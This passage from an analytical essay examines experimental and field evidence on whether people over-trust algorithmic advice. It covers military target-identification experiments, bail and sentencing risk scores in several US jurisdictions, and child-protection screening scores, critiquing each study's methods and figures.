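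Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but they seem to have counted all the easy rounds with AI advice. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI, so about 524 easy rounds should have included AI advice. The study reports 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and the study reports 1,592. Since the advice was random, it should have contradicted people in only about half of these rounds.

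If the totals cover every round, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds. The researchers recorded 229 of these as aversion, or nearly nine in ten. But a cadet who keeps a right answer after receiving correct advice has not rejected anything. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as they were in practice, this would account for around 200 of the 229. The real rate of aversion can't be worked out from the published figure, but it could be from the original data, by counting only rounds in which the first answer was wrong.

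The cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after advice from AI and 6.1 per cent after advice from a human analyst, a difference small enough to be chance. How the researchers described the adviser had more influence. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6 per cent when told that it was still being tested. The description made little difference to the civilians.

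Kahn and colleagues read this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In military operations, it would be sensible to trust a system more if it had passed extensive tests. In the experiment, however, the system's description was unrelated to whether its advice was right. The cadets responded to a claim they could not check, and an exaggerated claim from a supplier might have influenced them just as much.

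### A robot that answered at random

Civilians were much easier to sway in an earlier pair of experiments. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Each person took part in a simulated drone mission with a robot partner. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried.

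The robot then gave its own opinion. It disagreed with the participant in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

| When the robot disagreed | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw | 61.9% | 66.7% |
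| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy afterwards | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The students' accuracy began well above chance and ended close to it. The robot's appearance made little difference. Students responded similarly to a life-sized robot in the room and to a projection of it, and online adults changed their identifications 65 per cent of the time even when the adviser was a plain machine that sent text.

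Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. They suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty, since it admitted it could make mistakes and disagreed with them half the time. But the disagreements were weak evidence of a fault, because two independent judges who were each right 72 per cent of the time would disagree in about 40 per cent of cases. That is roughly five rounds out of 12, compared with six for the robot. Participants never learned which answers were correct, so they had almost no way to discover that the robot was guessing.

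The participants also had reason to think the robot might be better at the task than they were. It told them that it could process this kind of image, and the online adults rated its ability well above their own. The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, and some participants might have deferred just as readily to another person who claimed to have seen the pictures clearly.

Holbrook and colleagues state that the task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets, and none of the samples was military. The experiments are good evidence that people who are unsure of what they saw will accept bad advice about killing, even after seeing pictures of children a mistake could harm. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often a trained officer would do so.

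### Trainees who relied on their own eyes

Labels on a video screen made no detectable difference to the choices of trainee officers in Australia. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short films in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who remotely controlled a weapon and protected soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The rules required trainees to positively identify hostile intent before shooting.

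Some films carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, some correct and some wrong. Compared with films that had no labels, neither the correct nor the wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them. The experiment had only 81 participants, so it could also have missed a moderate effect.

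Wrong labels did not mislead the trainees, but correct labels did not help them either, and in one series of films they needed help. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper version of those films, trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera. In most of the camera films, they shot someone whom the rules protected. A trainee who does that despite a correct label makes the same kind of error that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the crew of the Vincennes.

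The statistical model averages the effect of labels across the rifle and camera films, so it may hide a benefit in the camera films alone. Even so, Dobos and colleagues reasonably attribute the overall result to the trainees trusting what they could see for themselves.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the four sets of experiments side by side.

| Experiments | Participants | Could they check the advice? | Was any advice wrong? | Result |
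|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | They saw source data in the second experiment | None mentioned | Less willing to approve strikes on software's advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Yes, in the easy rounds | About half | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 558 civilians | Only from memory | About half | Most reversed their answer when the robot disagreed |
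| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes, by watching the film | Some | Labels had no detectable effect |

People's certainty in their own judgement explains much of the pattern. Cadets could look at the wings again and the Australian trainees could watch the stranger's hands, but Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a picture. The students who deferred to the robot averaged 49 per cent confidence in their first answer, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept it.

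In this respect, an officer reviewing a membership score is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. Nobody can see membership of an armed group in a face or hear it in a voice, whereas a wing tip is visible in a photograph. The cadets' good results are therefore weak evidence that they would catch a false positive on a list of suspected fighters.

The Israeli personnel also could not observe membership or intent directly, yet they were wary of the software, probably in part because they could treat refusal as the cautious choice. Holbrook's team deliberately removed that option by telling participants that enemies left alive would kill civilians. Participants were still less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian, so people may resist advice to kill more strongly than advice to hold fire.

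In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in AI systems described in an invented war, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted systems more when people shared control (0.68) than when the systems were fully autonomous (0.59).

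The survey measured officers' stated trust, not whether they followed recommendations. The officers also knew how many civilians had died when they answered, so a low score may reflect disapproval of the outcome more than doubt about the system's accuracy. Still, the results contradict the idea that senior officers accept whatever a machine recommends. They cared about precision, control and civilian deaths, all of which ought to affect a decision to use such a system.

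Experience with AI may also matter, though the relationship isn't linear. The civilians in Kahn's comparison came from a larger experiment by Horowitz and Kahn (2023) with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that experiment, people with a little AI background were the most prone to automation bias, and those with more were better calibrated. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

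The top end of that curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions in a short AI quiz correctly. Among the 236 cadets, 33 did. In the later comparison, AI background did not predict who would follow wrong advice after the researchers controlled for whether someone was a cadet. That analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve.

### Volume, fatigue, orders and anger

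None of these experiments reproduced the conditions soldiers work under in a war. The most obvious difference is the workload. Kahn's participants judged ten aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, while an officer such as B. went through dozens of names a day, spending about 20 seconds on each. Haste alone doesn't explain why people miss errors, since the cadets had even less time for each aircraft. They could use those few seconds well because the evidence was in front of them, whereas an officer like B. had no proof in front of him of who was carrying a phone.

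Participants in Kahn's and Holbrook's experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, so they had a judgement to defend. An officer working through a list of flagged people sees the software's conclusion first and may never form an independent one. The experiments may therefore understate how much a flag influences officers.

They also contained far more wrong advice than an army would tolerate. If officers learn that a system is wrong half the time, they will soon stop using it. If it is wrong one time in ten, as the Israeli military's sample suggested for Lavender, officers may see a long run of good results and stop looking for errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate score would produce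 fewer false positives, but reviewers might miss a larger share of those that remained.

None of the experiments could fully measure mistakes of inaction. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act when no advice came. Experiments that present one aircraft or strike at a time also cannot test Talbert's concern about options that never reach the commander.

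The effects of fatigue and fear are harder to predict. Lushenko notes that a survey does not recreate the lost sleep and anxiety of a crisis, and Holbrook and colleagues concede that their task was not particularly stressful. The crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data under stress, while the Patriot crew accepted a false classification, so tired or frightened people may not always rely more on machines. Stress may make people worse at weighing a machine's information against their own, which could produce either error.

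Orders can make an officer's trust in the software almost irrelevant. An officer who rejects a recommendation may have to explain the decision to a superior who wants more targets, whereas participants in an experiment do not. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants, the result will be just as harmful as if the staff themselves had trusted it too much, but the cause will be a decision higher up. A Georgia Tech commentary (2026) argues that lax Israeli rules of engagement probably contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias did.

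Orders could therefore explain why officers in Gaza approved the software's targets so readily while participants in the Israeli experiments were more hesitant. Another reader at Schneier on Security suggested a simpler explanation, that people behave more carefully when they are observed. Researchers could test the first explanation by having teams work under a commander who sets a quota, and the second by hiding the purpose of the study. Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments for a similar reason.

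Anger could raise the number of approvals without any change in trust, because an officer who wants revenge has less reason to check whether a recommendation is right, be it from a program or a colleague. According to the reader who described its source data, *Black Box Warfare* also found that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. This account is second-hand but plausible, and the finding would matter a great deal in a war that began with a massacre.

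## Do civilian risk scores change what judges decide?

Experiments with soldiers have to simulate real decisions, but American courts have used risk scores on real defendants for years. In Wisconsin and Utah, researchers randomly chose the cases in which judges would see a score. In both states, showing judges the score increased the share of decisions that matched its recommendation by about six percentage points.

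Most of the evidence is about bail. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return for trial or to require money first. The main risks of release are that the person will miss court or commit a crime before trial.

### What the judge sees

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use, is a points table much like the one in the invented town. Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and gives a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn these results into a recommendation, so people with identical scores can get different recommendations in different counties.

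COMPAS, a commercial product, rates people from 1 to 10 on risks such as reoffending and violence. Its maker publishes little about how it works. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes it as a black-box machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on scores in court, cite researchers who tried to reconstruct it and found something close to a simple weighted sum.

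Neither tool is very accurate. In studies of six bail tools, including these two, the tools gave a higher risk score to a person who went on to misbehave than to one who did not between 64 and 73 per cent of the time. Random scoring would do so 50 per cent of the time.

### The Dane County trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real bail hearings, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court commissioners made the decisions, although most papers on the trial call them judges. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and in even-numbered cases staff gave the commissioner a printout of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores, the criminal history behind them and the recommendation. In every case, the commissioner also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers could describe the defendant's job, family and ties to the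 area.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year and found little overall effect. Commissioners released about 75 per cent of people without payment in each half of the trial (705 in each). There were hints that the PSA made them more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. Without the PSA, commissioners released 79 per cent of women without payment, compared with 84 per cent with it, but the sample included only 400 women, and chance could produce a gap of that size.

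An unchanged average can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to compare each decision with the PSA's recommendation. They could do this for both halves of the trial because staff had calculated the PSA for every case, whether or not the commissioner saw it. Decisions matched the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time when commissioners had not seen it and 75.5 per cent when they had. The rise of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) was probably not due to chance. The researchers found no gain in the accuracy of the decisions.

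Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without the score. An observer who saw only the cases with a printout might wrongly conclude that commissioners followed the PSA three times out of four. For the same reason, an army's report of how often its officers agree with a system doesn't show how often the system changed their decisions.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues published the final results, based on the full data, in January 2024. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, they describe the changes in decisions as modest but statistically significant. The effect was larger than average for some people. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, commissioners released 58 per cent without payment when they had no PSA and 45 per cent when they had it. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

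None of this detectably changed what happened afterwards. Of the people whose commissioner had the PSA, 28 per cent had a new arrest or citation before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent of the rest. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change detectably either. Griffin and colleagues suggest this may be because the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and because bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

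If that estimate is right, the trial was very unlikely to detect an effect on crime. Changing six decisions in every hundred would alter about three outcomes in every thousand cases if one person in twenty responds to the decision. The lack of a detected effect on crime is therefore weak evidence about whether commissioners relied on the score.

The trial may also have understated that reliance. The same commissioners heard cases with and without the printout, so someone who saw it in every second hearing could have started to look for the same risk factors in the others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations built on the Dane County records to show how much an experiment's design could shift the measured effect on decisions. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the PSA whenever the commissioner did, so some of its effect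 may have come through their arguments.

### Utah's paper files

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a newer and larger trial, covering 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Judges made the first bail decision online, without a hearing or lawyers. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal records they chose to look up and, for a randomly chosen half of defendants, the PSA. The figures below are calculated from the counts and percentages published for each trial.

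| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, with PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released without payment, all cases | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| Released without payment when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Released without payment when the PSA recommended something stricter | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

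In Dane County, the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) were generally harsher than the commissioners' own decisions, and the PSA's largest effect was to make commissioners require cash bail more often. In Utah, judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations, and the PSA led them to release more people. Whether risk scores make judges stricter or more lenient therefore depends on how the local recommendations compare with what judges were already doing.

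The Utah trial covered almost 10,000 cases, so the rise in releases is very unlikely to be due to chance. But judges who saw the PSA still refused release without payment to more than 70 per cent of the people for whom it was recommended. About 17 per cent of people were rearrested within two years in cases with the PSA and 16 per cent in cases without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper uses the trial mainly to illustrate a statistical method, so a full report on the trial could refine these numbers.

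### Kentucky, Texas and Virginia

Randomised trials compare cases over the same period. Studies of whole states can show what happens as judges get used to a score, although other changes in the courts can distort the comparison.

In June 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The main study of the change, by the legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018), found that judges then drifted back towards their old habits, and that the effect on how many people actually left jail was much smaller. The two effects can differ because some of the people released without payment under the new policy would otherwise have paid bail and left jail anyway.

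*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compares cases from just before and after a large Texas county introduced a risk assessment policy overnight. Release on bonds that required no money rose by 6.5 per cent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 per cent, but neither effect lasted more than two months. This makes it less likely that the drift in Kentucky was a local accident. Neither study establishes why the drift happened. Judges may have lost interest in the score, or they may have become more cautious after someone they released committed a notorious crime.

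Virginia uses risk scores in sentencing, which has more aims than bail. The state introduced them in the early 2000s to help judges find people convicted of less serious felonies who could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, and that these changes roughly cancelled out. The version published in 2024 reports no detectable fall in imprisonment or gain in public safety. As in Kentucky, judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

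Judges in Virginia also departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. They were especially lenient towards young defendants, whom the score rated as high risk because young people reoffend more often. Many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, so they could believe the prediction and still reject the recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, marital status and employment were also associated with more lenient sentences than the score recommended, while Black defendants received longer ones. The last result may reflect racial bias, though judges seldom record their reasons for departing from a score.

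Statewide averages hide large differences between judges. In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac reported "tremendous variation" in how closely individual judges in Kentucky and Virginia followed the recommendations. A defendant's chance of benefiting from a low score therefore depended a good deal on the judge.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that scores have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Judges who ignore so many recommendations are clearly not deferring to the scores wholesale, so the second conclusion is right in that sense. It is less well supported for the decisions that did change, because those changes may be mistaken even if they affect only six decisions in a hundred.

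Their first conclusion also fits poorly with one of the reviews they cite. That review pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower where courts used risk assessment. If half of defendants would otherwise have been jailed, that would cut the share to about 39 per cent, a large effect. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the smaller effects in the randomised trials deserve more weight.

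### Believing a score and sharing the blame

A judge might follow a risk score because it changes what they believe about the defendant, or because an official tool's recommendation makes them feel safer acting on what they already believed.

Kentucky's 2011 policy let Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, test whether risk scores influence judges only by changing their beliefs about defendants. Judges there could already see whether the score rated someone as low, moderate or high risk. The new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate but, unlike ICE's 2017 revision, did not change how the score was calculated. A judge who had been using the ratings therefore learned nothing new about the defendant. If scores work only through beliefs, that judge's decisions should have stayed the same.

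After the policy recommended leniency for cases rated below high risk, judges' decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50 per cent relative to high-risk cases, which had no such recommendation. Some of this rise could have come from judges who had ignored the ratings until the policy made them pay attention. Albright estimated that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the remainder, Albright attributed a rise of 30 to 40 per cent to the recommendation itself, among people close to the threshold between moderate and high risk.

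Albright also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no previous convictions, no missed court dates and no other risk factors. Any judge could see without a score that they were low risk, yet lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

An invented example shows how blame could produce this result. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of committing a crime if released. The judge rates the harm of demanding bail at 1.5 units, and the personal harm they would suffer if the defendant committed a crime after release, including bad headlines, at 10. The expected harm of release is 2 units (20 per cent of 10), so the judge demands bail. Now suppose the judge receives an official recommendation to release. They could point to it if the defendant committed a crime, so the personal harm falls to 6. The expected harm of release drops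 to 1.2 units, and the judge releases the defendant even though the estimated risk has not changed.

Albright's results fit this explanation but do not prove it. They are good evidence that the recommendation did something other than inform judges about risk. Judges could also have taken it as a sign of what the legislature wanted, or used it as a convenient default when they were busy. PBS Wisconsin reported a remark at a Dane County hearing that could fit several of these explanations. The prosecution wanted a man with three pending cases to pay $300 to be released, and the defence asked for release without payment. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment".

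Elections provide separate evidence that personal consequences affect judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, published in 2024, examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct changed little. Defendants are unlikely to have become more dangerous just before the election and less dangerous just after it, so a change in judges' beliefs about risk probably doesn't explain the pattern. The judges may have become stricter with everyone they considered dangerous, rather than more willing to follow the recommendations, but that too would be a response to the political consequences of a mistake.

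### From the bench to the targeting cell

Utah's trial is the closest civilian match to an officer reviewing names on a screen, because judges worked alone from brief files and heard from nobody. The PSA changed their decisions about as much as it changed those of commissioners who heard from lawyers on both sides, so removing the hearing apparently does not, by itself, make people defer to a score. But Utah's judges could still weigh the PSA against a police account and criminal records. The small effects in court are therefore a poor guide to how far an officer with only a score and a recorded voice would follow the score.

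Shared blame could also affect decisions in a military organisation, where people answer to superiors for their mistakes. Whether it favoured release or detention would depend on which mistakes come to light. A bail judge fears releasing someone who then commits a crime, because the crime will become widely known, while a needless detention goes unnoticed. A detention board faces the same imbalance. A recommendation to release could therefore help its members free people they already consider harmless, and a "high threat" rating could make release feel much riskier even if it added no new information.

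Targeting has a different imbalance. If an officer spares a man who later kills soldiers, the officer's own side is likely to find out. If the officer approves a strike on the wrong man, the error may never be discovered, especially if the army has stopped checking whom its strikes killed. Abraham's sources said Israel's army had stopped checking after strikes on junior members. An officer who expects no investigation has little need for a recommendation to protect him from blame. Where investigations are likely, a recommendation to attack would protect him as Kentucky's recommendation protected judges who released people.

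The drift back to old habits probably depends on judicial independence. Judges in Kentucky were free to rely less on the score over time, whereas a commander can order staff to use a list, measure how many names they approve and replace those who approve too few. Reliance can also grow over time, as B.'s account of the shrinking checks on Lavender's names suggests.

Targeting officers also seem less likely than judges to depart from a score in a person's favour. Judges in Virginia could be merciful to a young man with a job because they knew about the job and because a sentence partly reflects what someone deserves. Nobody appears before a targeting officer to describe a man's work or family, and his youth may count as a sign that he is a fighter. A detention board could hear such facts if it lets the detainee or a representative speak.

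In court, the first decision is also seldom final. A defendant in Utah who could not pay bail might be released at a later hearing, where a lawyer could argue that the score had missed something. Periodic review gives detainees a similar chance, though more slowly, but a strike can't be reversed. A shift of six decisions in a hundred did not change crime rates in Dane County, but the same shift in targeting would mean six more or six fewer people attacked for every hundred names an officer reviewed.

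## When people overrule a score, do they decide better?

Judges in Kentucky, Virginia and Utah rejected many of the recommendations they saw. An override can correct a mistake or introduce one, and the number of overrides does not show which happened more often.

### The outcomes nobody sees

To evaluate an override, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. A court can learn whether someone misbehaved after a judge released them despite a score that favoured detention, but if the judge detains someone whose score favoured release, nobody learns how that person would have behaved if released.

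Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 12 of them misbehave, a rate of 15 per cent. Suppose that following a risk score would also have released 80 people, and that the judge released 70 of them, 8 of whom misbehaved. The judge jailed the other 10. If none of those 10 would have misbehaved, the score's rate is 10 per cent, which is better than the judge's. If all of them would have, its rate is 22.5 per cent, which is much worse. The judge's records can't show whether the score is better, because they don't show how those 10 people would have behaved if released.

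Researchers get round this by comparing judges, because many courts assign cases more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a second judge receives 100 similar defendants and releases 90. Since the court knows how all 90 behaved, a researcher can use the score to pick the 10 riskiest, treat them as detained, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 released by the stricter judge.

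In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York City's bail judges with a machine-learning score that the judges never saw. In their simulations, using the score could have reduced crime (mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without any more crime.

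Ashesh Rambachan later studied New York's judges, assuming less about what they were trying to achieve. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Rambachan also found that letting a model decide the cases where judges made such mistakes would work better than leaving every decision to the judges. But both New York studies compare judges with a model, so neither shows what happens when a judge can see the score and reject it.

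### Sixty-two judges with the power to overrule

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received reports with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain.

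Some of these overrides reflect only a different threshold. A judge who wants to jail fewer people will release some whose scores are above the cut-off for detention, even if the judge ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the score. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's decisions with releasing the same share of defendants by score. If a judge released 90 per cent of defendants, they compared that with releasing the 90 per cent who had the lowest scores. To estimate how those people would have behaved, they looked at how misconduct varied between strict and lenient judges and extended the trend to a judge who released everyone. Without the random assignment of cases, they could have concluded only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the score.

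With it, they estimated 90 per cent. They also estimated that 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had chosen the same number of people at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a margin of error from about 41 to 97 per cent. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the score.

About 15.9 per cent of the people the judges released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7 per cent if the city had released everybody. Since the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, this implies that roughly 9 per cent of the people they jailed would have misbehaved if released. The judges may therefore have jailed people who were, on average, safer than those they released, although the margin of error is wide enough for the opposite to be true. Releasing everybody would still have led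 to slightly more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding on release, so misconduct is a reasonable measure of their overrides. The results also barely changed when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society. Elsewhere, people may overrule a score for other reasons. An officer who rejects a proposed strike because children are in the house has not made a mistake about whether the target is a fighter, so researchers could not grade that override by the target's identity alone.

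### What the better judges did differently

About one judge in ten did better than the score. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group. The stronger judges overrode the score at least as often as the weaker ones, and both groups used the facts behind it in much the same way. Experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

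The groups differed in how they used facts that the score left out. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They gave too little weight to warnings that predicted misconduct, such as a court officer's note that the defendant threatened others. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race.

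The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' release rate hardly changed.

This part of the evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers sorted judges by their results before looking for differences between them. The results were not just luck, though, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half fairly well.

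These judges had little information to add to the score. They usually made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor almost never attended. In the Dane County trial, commissioners heard from lawyers on both sides, and the score alone would have done worse than they did at classifying defendants.

### A software fault in child protection

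Staff on a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at knowing when to overrule a score. They decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home or receive another report. The software marked the highest-risk cases for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

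The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zero, so the software had sometimes displayed a score that was too high or too low. It would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores for real families on purpose, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to examine whether staff followed the wrong scores.

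Staff investigated 66 per cent of all the cases that the software marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They were better at catching errors when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The results tended to support their choices, as more than half of the underrated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the others they investigated.

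Staff had two sources of information that the fault did not affect. One was the call itself, in which a teacher or neighbour might describe what had just happened to the child. The other was the county's records, which the score was supposed to summarise. Staff could look up a family's history there and see the entries that the software had counted as zero. Rereading the phone records of Sami, the policeman in the earlier example, would not help in this way, because the calls in them really happened.

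The Allegheny results are less reassuring about false positives, the error that matters most on a target list. Staff investigated most of the families that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff noticed when a score was too high. The staff had also learned the job before the score existed, so newer colleagues might be worse at spotting its mistakes. The study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the software should have displayed, so it can't show how often staff caught errors in a score that was working as designed.

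A randomised trial in Colorado is stronger evidence that such staff can use a score well. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five social workers. For a randomly chosen half of families, the team could see a score based mainly on the family's past contact with the authorities. The score did not reflect the new allegation, which a team member had just read aloud.

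Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams could see the score. Those teams did not carry out more investigations overall, and they did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that having the family's history in a single number left them more time to discuss what had changed. A combined measure of harm was also lower, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

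Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using the score did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting software decide would have been illegal. The estimate is plausible, since a score that leaves out the new allegation will miss a child with no history who has just been badly hurt.

### Can people tell when a score is wrong?

Laboratory experiments can test people's judgement without the extra information a reviewer might have. In 2019 Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 Americans online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person judged 40 real cases. The researchers graded the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the bail cases, people working alone averaged 0.750,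 people with a score averaged 0.774, and the score alone averaged 0.803.

The score helped, but people lost some of its benefit by departing from it. Their confidence did not indicate how accurate they were, and they could not tell how accurate the score had been. Green and Chen tried five ways of presenting the score in each of two settings. People relied more on better predictions in only one of the ten combinations.

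The defendant's race affected how participants used the score. When the basic version of the score was higher than people's usual estimate, participants moved about halfway towards it if the defendant was Black, but only about an eighth of the way if the defendant was white.

In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) warned of "an empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions adopt algorithms to improve human decisions and then ask the same humans to correct the algorithms. The earlier experiments support this worry, but they set people a nearly impossible task. The descriptions contained only the facts that the score already used, plus race and gender in the bail cases, so participants had almost nothing to help them catch an error. They also all saw predictions from the same model, and its accuracy varied between participants only because each saw a different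 40 cases. Even an expert would struggle to notice the difference.

### When people and software together do best

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, software alone and the two together. People with software did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of the normal spread of results), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. Picking the better one after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance when the two are close, but probably not by enough to explain the 0.23 gap.

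The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the software, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the software was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the software's alone. One group of researchers tested both situations with the same design and equally accurate software.

| Task | People alone | Software alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
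| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

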